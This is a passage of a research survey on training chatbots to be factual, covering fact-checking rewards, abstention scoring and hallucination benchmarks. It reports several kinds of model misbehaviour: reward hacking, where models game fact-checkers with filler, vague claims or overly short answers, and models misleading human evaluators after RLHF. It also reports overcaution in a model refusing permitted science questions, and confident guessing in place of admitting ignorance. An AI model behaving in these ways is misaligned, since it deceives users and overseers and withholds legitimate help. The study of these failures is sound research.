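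The replication does not change the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. But the story experiments show what can happen when a reward model has no means of checking the answer, and RLHF does not have to work that way. Wen and his co-authors' own results also suggest this. When the models were rewarded for being correct, their accuracy improved and they misled evaluators far less often. A developer of a chatbot with search should therefore give the reward model enough of each source to check the claims, whereas GopherCite's reward model was given only the quotation.

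### Expert raters and more time

Experts find more errors, as the comparison between Hosking's crowdworkers and the researchers shows. But Wen's programming evaluators had relevant experience, and they still accepted almost half of the wrong programs written by the model after RLHF. None of these researchers trained one chatbot on expert ratings and another on ordinary ratings, so their results do not show how much expert ratings would improve a chatbot.

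Giving raters more time should help too. The correct answers to the story questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. However, Wen and colleagues did not test different time limits, so we do not know how much a few extra minutes would help. Longer ratings would also require much more labor. At ten minutes each, WebGPT's 21,548 comparisons took about 3,600 hours, so doubling the time would add another 3,600.

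A cheaper change is to have raters look for specific errors before they give an overall score. When Hosking's crowdworkers did this, their overall scores depended more on the errors they had found, but this does nothing about errors that raters miss. Using several raters per answer averages out random mistakes, but not a preference that most of them share.

### Help from other models

A model can assist raters by criticising an answer, breaking it into smaller parts or writing tests for a program. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on these methods has not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, where raters most need help.

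The researchers tested one automatic detector, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had used this method to spot flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, and it scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. It did little better than guessing on the programs written after RLHF. A detector that works on deliberate deception may therefore miss errors that arise by accident in training. Other automatic checkers compare each claim with retrieved documents.

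Nakano and colleagues suggested debate as a remedy for selective references. Two models argue for opposite answers, and each has an incentive to bring up evidence the other left out. In 2024 Khan and colleagues reported that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also reports a benefit, but in training with feedback from an AI model instead of a person. Debate may work less well on the open web, where a persuasive page exists for almost any claim and the judge still has to decide which sources to trust.

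### Correcting scores for style

Developers can also leave the ratings as they are and remove the effect of style afterwards. With the formula used for Search Arena, they can estimate how much length and citations affect votes, then rank the chatbots by their strengths, s, as if all their answers had the same length and number of citations.

Correcting ratings for a feature such as length only works if someone has thought to measure that feature. It can also remove too much, since a longer answer sometimes contains more useful information, and a correction for the number of citations would penalise supporting citations along with irrelevant ones. The effect of length was less than half as strong for factual questions as for all requests together, so a single correction would not suit every kind of question.

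Shapira and colleagues propose a similar correction during training, which subtracts a penalty from an answer's score when it agrees with a user's false belief. In the example where agreeing answers scored one point higher, a one-point penalty would keep the share of agreeing answers at 20%. They proved that the right penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained chatbot as little as possible. They did not test the correction, but they cite 2024 experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which penalizing agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

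The penalty requires a program that can detect agreement with the user even when an answer only hints at it. If the program makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot may learn to exploit them during training instead. The developer also has to know which of the users' beliefs are false. That is easy for test questions with known answers, but for ordinary conversations someone still has to check the facts.

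## Replacing human raters with automatic fact-checking

A program can retrieve documents to check an answer as well as to write one. The GopherCite team had already generated some of its comparisons without raters, and later researchers removed human raters from this part of training altogether. An automatic checker looks up the chatbot's claims and scores their accuracy, and developers train the chatbot on those scores.

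Automatic fact-checking is attractive mainly because it costs less than human raters. Xilun Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cite an estimate of $4 for a person to check one long answer. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model writes during training. Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, scored eight answers to each of 16 questions at every training step, and a typical run had 2,000 steps. At $4 each, checking those 256,000 answers by hand would have cost about a million dollars.

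### From an answer to a score

In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues published SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which many later studies used. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, replaces vague words such as "he" with names, and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question.
2. For each claim, the model writes a Google query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query, five times in all.
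3. The model decides whether the results support the claim.
4. The program combines the verdicts, for example into the share of claims that the results support.

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) compared SAFE's verdicts with those of two postgraduate students, who spent about ten hours on some 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. SAFE matched the students' agreed verdict on whether a cited source existed and was correctly described 94.0% of the time, about as often as the students matched each other. It matched their agreed verdict on whether the source contained the claim 81.8% of the time, while the students matched each other 92.5% of the time.

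Part of that gap probably comes from a known flaw: SAFE never opens a page. Its search tool returns only titles and snippets, the short extracts that appear under search results. If the evidence is in a table or a footnote, SAFE may reject a true claim, and an ambiguous snippet may lead it to accept a false one. Fan and colleagues' judge reads the full text and matched the students on 87.9% of the same verdicts.

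SAFE is cheap compared with a human rater, but it is slow for an automatic checker. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another with GPT-4. The fixed instructions for two of its steps cost about $1.70 per 100 claims, not counting the text being checked. SAFE also runs five searches per claim, many of which return the same results. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a checker that runs one search per claim. It agreed with human annotators 89.3% of the time, more often than SAFE did, at less than a seventh of the cost.

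### VeriScore and unsupported claims

Song and colleagues built their own checker, VeriScore, because SAFE treats everything in an answer as a fact to check. From one text about Longwood House, SAFE extracted separate claims that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world, so a single sentence can count several times. VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence, and skips advice, opinions and fiction. Annotators preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

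VeriScore then runs one search for each claim and checks the claim against up to ten snippets. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it. For example, "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is unsupported if the results confirm the founder and the year but don't mention California.

When annotators judged 320 claims against their search results, they found support for 55% and contradictions for under 3%. They could not settle the other 42%. One claim in the study was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No snippet mentioned both the era and stuffed tigers, so VeriScore marked the claim unsupported, although it may be true.

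To combine the verdicts, VeriScore uses both the accuracy of an answer and its level of detail. If an answer makes T claims and the search results support S of them, then

P = S/T, R = min(S/K, 1), F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

P is precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported. K is the typical number of claims in answers to that kind of question, so R is low for an answer with few supported claims. Suppose K is 24. An answer with 12 supported claims out of 15 has a P of 0.8, an R of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.62. An answer consisting of one supported claim has a P of 1 but an F1 of only 0.08.

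### Preference pairs ranked by accuracy

One way to train on these scores is to convert them into the same kind of preferences that human raters give. The model writes several answers to each question, the checker scores them, and a more accurate answer is marked as preferred over a less accurate one. FactTune and FLAME, two methods from 2024, work this way.

They train the chatbot with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. DPO uses the same logistic formula as a reward model, but it calculates each answer's score from the chatbot itself:

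r(x, y) = β ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

An answer's score is high if the chatbot is more likely to give it than the starting model was. Training raises the score of the accurate answer in each pair relative to the inaccurate one.

Xilun Chen and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept the pair with the largest difference in precision, if that difference was more than ten points. The two answers also had to be within about 10% of each other in length. Accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false claims, so without this rule the model could have learned just to be brief.

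Training on accurate examples, followed by DPO on 3,700 pairs, raised the model's average precision on six sets of questions from 45.0% to 67.8%. But its answers became less useful. GPT-4o preferred them to the original model's answers only 37.8% of the time.

### Rewarding the share of correct claims

DPO trains the model on answers it wrote before training began, so those answers become less representative of its output as it changes. Reinforcement learning scores new answers throughout training, which requires a fast checker. According to *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), scoring one answer with VeriScore took about 33 searches and 336,000 tokens of reading. Xilun Chen and colleagues ran the searches and verdicts in parallel on 32 graphics processors, which cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds.

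Their reward has three parts:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + S) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

The first part is the precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail. For the third, a language model compares the answer with one from the original model and decides which is better. The table shows the results for different combinations of these parts, averaged over the six sets of questions.

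| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the least popular answers. It had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer received high VeriScore marks for both accuracy and detail. The judge of relevance largely solved this problem and lowered precision by less than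 two points compared with rewarding accuracy alone.

### The all-or-nothing reward

Tong Chen and colleagues use a reward of 1 if the checker finds no error in an answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer with nine true claims out of ten therefore earns 0, whereas it would earn 0.9 under a reward based on the share of correct claims.

The model gains much more by leaving out a doubtful claim under the all-or-nothing reward than under the share of correct claims. Suppose nine claims are certainly true and the model could add a tenth that has a 70% chance of being true. Leaving it out earns 1 under either reward. Adding it earns an average of 0.97 under the share of correct claims and 0.7 under the all-or-nothing reward, so the expected loss rises from 0.03 to 0.3.

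The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. It gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely.

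With the same formula, rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 also produce advantages of 1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for the others. A reward based on the share of correct claims can therefore push the model strongly towards an answer that contains a false claim, because the alternatives were slightly worse. Under the all-or-nothing reward, all four answers would earn 0, and the model would learn nothing from that question, including which answer came closest to being correct.

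The researchers trained on factual questions that people had asked OpenAI's chatbots. For each question, they searched Google using the existing answer and stored up to ten pages. During training, a BM25 search picked eight passages that matched the new answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared them with the whole answer in a single pass. It checked only for contradictions, so it accepted claims that the passages did not mention. Because this method did not split answers into separate claims, training was two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

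The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The first column gives the share of claims in long answers that were wrong or unsupported, averaged over two sets of questions. The second gives the share of short questions the model answered incorrectly when it was allowed to say "I don't know". AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare the quality of answers to general requests.

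| Training | Long answers: bad claims | Short questions: wrong answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on accuracy | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Tong Chen and colleagues report a 39.3% relative reduction in hallucinations, from 61.9% to 37.5%. The AlpacaEval score dropped by only 1.4% of its original value, compared with 22.8% with the VeriScore reward. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the share of bad claims fell from 66.2% to 37.7%, and the AlpacaEval score rose slightly. Rewarding general quality, as judged by a language model, made long answers less accurate.

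Neither version of the chatbot could look anything up when it answered. Only the checker used the pages, so the model improved mainly by becoming more selective. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the number of bad claims fell from about 21 to 5. The model also learned to decline many short questions that it would have got wrong.

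The 22.8% figure probably overstates how much worse continuous rewards are in general, because it comes from one test and the average over all ten fell by only two points. Tong Chen and colleagues' description of their VeriScore reward also doesn't include the relevance part that had kept answers useful in the Meta experiments.

### Smaller gains in repeat experiments

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models with either the all-or-nothing reward or the VeriScore reward and scored them by VeriScore's F1, which also gives credit for detail. The all-or-nothing reward barely changed Qwen3-8B's score, from 65.6 to 65.8. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 61.5 to 68.1, but the VeriScore reward did almost as well, at 68.0. These results suggest that the advantage of the all-or-nothing reward depends on the model and the measure. They don't contradict the original results,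 because the training questions were different and a model that drops false claims without adding true ones gains less on F1.

Luo and colleagues got better results by using the checker earlier, with VeriScore checking each step of the model's reasoning. The model learns to label its steps as reliable or unreliable and to base its final answer on the reliable ones. This raised Qwen3-8B to 69.1 and Llama-3.1-8B to 71.8, although the same kind of checker supplied both the labels and the final scores.

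In the largest independent comparison, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five training methods, including FLAME and the one from Xilun Chen's team, but not the all-or-nothing reward. They trained the same Llama model with each method and found no substantial improvement over the model without this training. They gave Chen's method only a tenth of the training that his team had used, which may be why it failed. Published gains in accuracy still deserve some caution until another team has reproduced them.

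### How models exploit a checker

During training, a model produces many kinds of answer, and as with human ratings, the kinds that raise the score become more common whether or not they are better.

The easiest way for a model to avoid errors is to write less. In one experiment by Tong Chen and colleagues, a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model led to very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter reward that failed any answer with an unsupported sentence. The share of Qwen3-4B's answers that were fully supported rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but the answers' coverage of what the questions called for fell from 45.9% to 33.4%. On a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, coverage fell by more than half.

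The checker's errors give short answers a further advantage. If it wrongly rejected 5% of true claims at random, an entirely true answer would pass about 60% of the time with ten claims, but only 21% of the time with thirty. A checker that looks only for contradictions should make fewer such errors, which may be one reason Tong Chen's models kept their correct claims.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to list in advance the points that a good answer should cover. Two language models draft a list for each question, and a third merges the drafts. The reward is then

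0.5 × support + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × relevance

An answer's support score is 1 if every sentence is supported and 0 otherwise. Its coverage score depends mainly on the required points, reaching 0.8 when the answer includes them all, and optional points make up the rest. For example, if a question has four required points, a fully supported answer that covers one of them and a fully supported answer that covers all four both earn 1 under the all-or-nothing reward. The combined reward gives them 0.58 and 0.92 if only the fuller answer wins the relevance comparison. With the combined reward, Qwen3-4B's coverage rose to 49.9%, but only 27.3% of its answers were fully supported, so much of the gain in accuracy was lost.

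*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models rewarded for satisfying a list of points learned to do so while getting worse at anything the list left out, such as accuracy or brevity. A stronger checker did not prevent this, because it applied the list correctly but the list was incomplete.

A model can also fall back on vague or irrelevant claims. Tong Chen and colleagues found that training on VeriScore produced broad, trivially true statements in place of specific ones. Amatya and colleagues found "filler", their term for true but off-topic claims, in about two fifths of long answers. When they counted only relevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points. The untrained model also produced filler, so training had not introduced it, but the reward they examined rose with the amount of filler. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), on a medical model, describes a related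 defence against padding, which groups claims that repeat the same fact and counts each group once.

Claims that nobody can check are harder to deal with. A checker that only looks for contradictions does not penalize an invented detail that no stored page mentions. Tong Chen and colleagues do not report that their models learned to exploit this. The error rate still fell in their final evaluation, which required support for each claim, so the problem was probably not widespread. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) adds the share of verifiable claims to the reward, along with relevance. However, a checker that requires support discourages true statements that are poorly documented online.

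### What still needs people

A developer can't tell from a rising score whether answers are becoming more accurate or the model is exploiting the checker, so someone has to judge a sample of claims independently. Two members of Amatya's team judged 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A developer could therefore mostly trust its approvals, but about a third of its rejections would penalize the model for claims that people considered supported. The two raters agreed on only 78% of the claims, so human verdicts are also imperfect.

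This check has to continue after training, because the model may have learned to make the kinds of claim that the checker gets wrong. Xilun Chen and colleagues did no human validation, citing its cost. They used different models for training and for the final scores, which guards against errors specific to one model but not against errors that both make. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) reports a small human test in which VeriScore's judgments matched people's as well on answers written with its help as on ordinary answers. However, that system used the checker while writing and was not trained against it for thousands of steps.

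People can also show which errors are most important to catch. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe images. They asked 65 volunteers to spot errors within 20 seconds, then penalised the model more for mistakes on questions that volunteers often got wrong. This raised accuracy on questions where errors were hard to spot by 6 to 10 points more than rewarding correctness alone. In a blind test, people also found the remaining errors easier to detect than the original model's. None of these studies tested this method on long written answers and web sources.

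Finally, someone has to choose the sources. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. Wikipedia leaves out many true details, while a web search may find a page that repeats a false one, and running the checker doesn't show which source is the better standard. Tong Chen and colleagues discarded questions for which they had found fewer than three pages, but finding three pages does little to ensure that any of them is reliable.

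## Training a chatbot to say it does not know

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

If no web page gives the date a chatbot is asked for and every candidate answer is a guess, neither search nor ratings can correct the answer, because one of the guesses will still be rated highest. A chatbot that always answers will therefore keep making errors wherever it lacks a fact and can't find it.

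Kalai and his co-authors describe an easily built program that makes no errors. It combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, so it can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. A chatbot that can decline to answer can therefore avoid errors even about facts that its training text mentions once or never. Getting it to decline the right questions is difficult, and much of the 2025 paper is about why developers have had little reason to try.

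### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by saying it does not know, as long as the guess has some chance of being right. A random guess at a birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

If two models have the same knowledge but one declines when unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses will get the higher score. Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and models, so they tend to select for guessing even if they don't intend to.

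Kalai and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's own models, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. The researchers then told both models to make their best guess because wrong answers would not be penalized. GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. This shows that GPT-5-mini scored lower on the original test because it declined to answer questions, not because it knew less.

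The researchers also reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a false answer.

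Kalai and his co-authors state that search does not remove the incentive to guess. Their argument does not depend on how a model arrives at its answers, so it also applies to models that retrieve documents. Search leaves fewer questions unanswered, but when it finds nothing conclusive, a guess still scores better than saying "I don't know". Search may also not prevent errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

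The argument proves that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Despite that incentive, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which declines most of these questions.

### Making wrong answers cost points

The remedy that Kalai and his co-authors propose is to pick a confidence threshold t and tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering is worth on average

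p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is zero when p equals t, positive above it and negative below it, so the best policy is to answer exactly when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3, as does the version in *Nature*.) At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. At 80%, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the model should answer. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. At a threshold of 0 there is no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

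Penalties like these are old. Indian university entrance exams use them, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and his co-authors go further by proposing that the question itself state the penalty, and that developers add penalties to the main tests they already use instead of creating more tests for hallucination. If the model can see the penalty, a single model can do best under every penalty by declining more often as the penalty rises, whereas with hidden penalties a model that declines often will win under some and one that rarely declines will win under others.

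A developer could also use these points as the reward in reinforcement learning, much as the all-or-nothing reward taught one small model to decline.

The researchers tried a simple way of reducing errors on SimpleQA to see how scoring affects the choice of method. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The table gives the share of questions each model got right and wrong. The share wrong is calculated from the published scores.

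| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the scoring deducted one point per error, every model scored higher with the check.

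Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. When the question included a penalty equivalent to 3 or 9 points for an error, all four models without the check scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. They declined more as the penalty rose, but they still overestimated how often they were right.

In ordinary use, people don't tell a chatbot how much harm an error could do. A wrong expansion of an acronym may do none, while a wrong weight limit for a lift could injure someone. Kalai and his co-authors acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a chatbot should be before it answers, so the developer or the chatbot has to judge the stakes.

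### How GopherCite declined

Any rule for declining requires an estimate of how good the answer is. GopherCite had learned in training to always answer, so Menick and colleagues added the option to decline afterwards. They used the reward model, which already scored every candidate answer, and set a single cutoff for all questions. If the score fell below the cutoff, the program replaced the answer with "I don't know".

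When GopherCite attempted only the 70% of questions with the highest scores from the reward model, the share of its answers that raters found plausible and supported rose from 80% to just over 90% for short questions, and from 67% to just over 80% for explanations. The reward model's score was also a better guide to which questions to decline than the probability GopherCite gave its own answer.

A system's coverage is the share of questions it attempts. Declining to answer can raise its accuracy on the questions it attempts, but not its accuracy on all questions. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini had a coverage of 36.8% and was right on about 43% of the questions it attempted, while o4-mini had a coverage of 97.4% and was right on 21% of the questions it attempted.

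GopherCite gives fewer bad answers when it declines some questions, but it also gives fewer good ones. If it answered all of 100 short questions, it would give 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. If it answered only 70, and 90% of those answers were good, it would give 63 good answers and 7 bad ones. Declining 30 questions avoids 13 bad answers but loses 17 good ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. Declining works better for explanations, where it avoids 19 bad answers and loses 11 good ones.

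A developer can choose a different balance by moving the cutoff, without retraining anything. But Menick and his co-authors tested this on the same two small sets of questions as before, and the reward model had learned to predict whether answers were plausible and supported, not whether they were true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters accepted the answer as plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA's questions, 59.3% of its answers were rated plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were true. A cutoff based on the same kind of rating would probably allow many of the false answers.

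### A test that counts wrong answers against the model

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests current models and deducts one point for each error. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The models have no search or other tools and are told that it is better to decline than to give a wrong answer. Another language model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

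The test reports accuracy over all questions and two further measures:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. It is calculated only over the questions that the model did not get right, so it is higher than the share of all questions answered wrongly, unless the model gets nothing right or nothing wrong.

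The next table compares GPT-5's results at the test's launch in November 2025 with those of three later Anthropic models. The September figures for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the December figures for Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some entries are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
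|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

In September the most accurate model, Fable 5.1, gave a wrong answer to 72.6% of the questions it did not get right. It attempted more questions than Fable 5, but its shares of right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 percentage points, so its net score did not change. Fable 5.2 then got a larger share right and a smaller share wrong. It took a revised version of the test, from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that were too easy. That change lowered most models' scores, so it does not explain the improvement.

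Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate in December, at 4%. A model with a lower rate is not necessarily more useful. A model that answered 20 of 100 questions correctly and 3 incorrectly, and declined the other 77, would have a hallucination rate of 3/80, or about 4%, but a net score of only 17. The next lowest rate was 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, and an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis page listed MiniCPM5-1B at 1%. Both models are very small and store few facts, so they probably have low rates because they decline most of the questions.

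The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 had correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of declining it, its rate would have risen from 12/21 to 12/20, or from 57% to 60%. The shares of right and wrong answers are therefore a better starting point for comparing models than the hallucination rate.

The net score has weaknesses too. At the launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. A one-point penalty is also suitable only if models should answer whenever they are more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 9 points per error, Fable 5.2 would lose 108 points for every 79 it gained, although it might decline more often if its instructions stated that penalty.

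Kalai and his co-authors complained that tests of hallucination seldom appear on the leaderboards that developers care about. That is beginning to change. Raschka writes in *AA Intelligence Index* that version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's main ranking gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations.

### Does the wording give errors away?

A chatbot can also answer and say that it is unsure. If it did this mainly when it was wrong, readers would know which answers to check. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, each with and without a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Raters marked an answer as hedged if it contained phrases such as "I think" or "might".

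The models did not hedge 75.3% of their wrong answers, so a reader who checked only the hedged answers would miss three quarters of the errors. This share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. If a reader saw one wrong answer and one right one, picked the less certain wording as the wrong one, and guessed at random when both sounded equally certain, the reader would be correct only 56% of the time.

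When the key detail was missing, the best response was usually to ask for it. The models asked for it or declined to answer on 33.7% of these questions. They answered the rest and were wrong 52.0% of the time, but only 5.7% of the answers stated what the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing.

These error rates are higher than in ordinary use because half of the questions were deliberately incomplete. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging. The raters agreed only moderately when they first marked hedges, but fully after they reread the definitions and marked the answers again. Still, wording was a weak signal in all five models.

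Asking the model for a percentage instead of a phrase does not fully solve the problem. As Kalai and his co-authors point out, a model that gave only wrong answers, each with a stated confidence of 0%, would be perfectly calibrated. Readers who ignored the percentage would still be misinformed.

### The cost of declining too often

Ordinary human ratings discourage a chatbot from saying "I don't know". Hosking's crowdworkers marked answers down more for refusing a reasonable request than for factual errors, and tended to score assertive answers higher. Sadi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which users relied on whatever confidence a model expressed, so a confident guess is more popular and more likely to mislead. A developer who wants a chatbot to admit when it doesn't know probably has to tell raters to prefer such admissions to wrong answers, or reward them separately.

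Raters have some reason to dislike refusals, because a chatbot that declines questions it could have answered is less useful. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives an extreme case from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Claude Fable 5 refused a question, the testing company Vals AI sent that question to an older Claude model, and the combined accuracy was 93.18%, the second-best result. With refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Anthropic's safety policies caused these refusals, not a lack of knowledge, but the person asking gets no answer in either case.

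If a chatbot with web search detects that it lacks a fact, it can search for it and say "I don't know" only if the search fails. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low hallucination rates may therefore suit systems with tools, even if they answer few questions correctly on their own. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%.

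## Measuring how many errors remain when search is on

A chatbot with web search can look up many facts that it would otherwise guess or decline to give. It still makes errors, but published error rates vary widely. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI released in December 2025, they range from 0.8% in one test to 52.6% in another. The tests differ in what they take the percentage of, how obscure the questions are, what counts as an error and who judges the answers.

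### Errors per claim and per answer

Suppose a chatbot writes 20 answers of 10 claims each, and 10 of the 200 claims are false. The error rate per claim is 10/200, or 5%. If the false claims appear in 8 of the answers, the error rate per answer is 8/20, or 40%. Someone who takes one fact from an answer has about a 5% chance of getting a false claim, but a whole answer pasted into a report has a 40% chance of containing at least one.

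The rate by claim does not determine the rate by answer. If all ten false claims were in a single answer, only 5% of the answers would contain an error, and if they were in ten different answers, 50% would. When each claim has the same independent chance e of being false, the share of answers with at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

where n is the number of claims per answer. The table shows how quickly this share grows with length.

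| False claims | Answers of 5 claims | Answers of 10 claims | Answers of 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% |

Errors tend to cluster. For example, one misread page can produce several bad claims in the same answer. The true share is therefore usually lower than the formula predicts. In the study of Google's AI Overviews, 11.0% of claims lacked support and an Overview had about 13 claims. The formula predicts that 78% of the Overviews would contain an unsupported claim, but only 58% did.

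### Short questions with known answers

In SimpleQA, each answer consists of one fact, so the two rates are the same. Kalai and colleagues reported that two of OpenAI's smaller models answered fewer than a quarter of its questions correctly without search. Fan and colleagues reported that, with search, GPT-4o answered 90% correctly and GPT-5 Thinking 95.1%. GPT-5 Thinking therefore answered at most 4.9% of the questions wrongly, since the remainder also includes any refusals.

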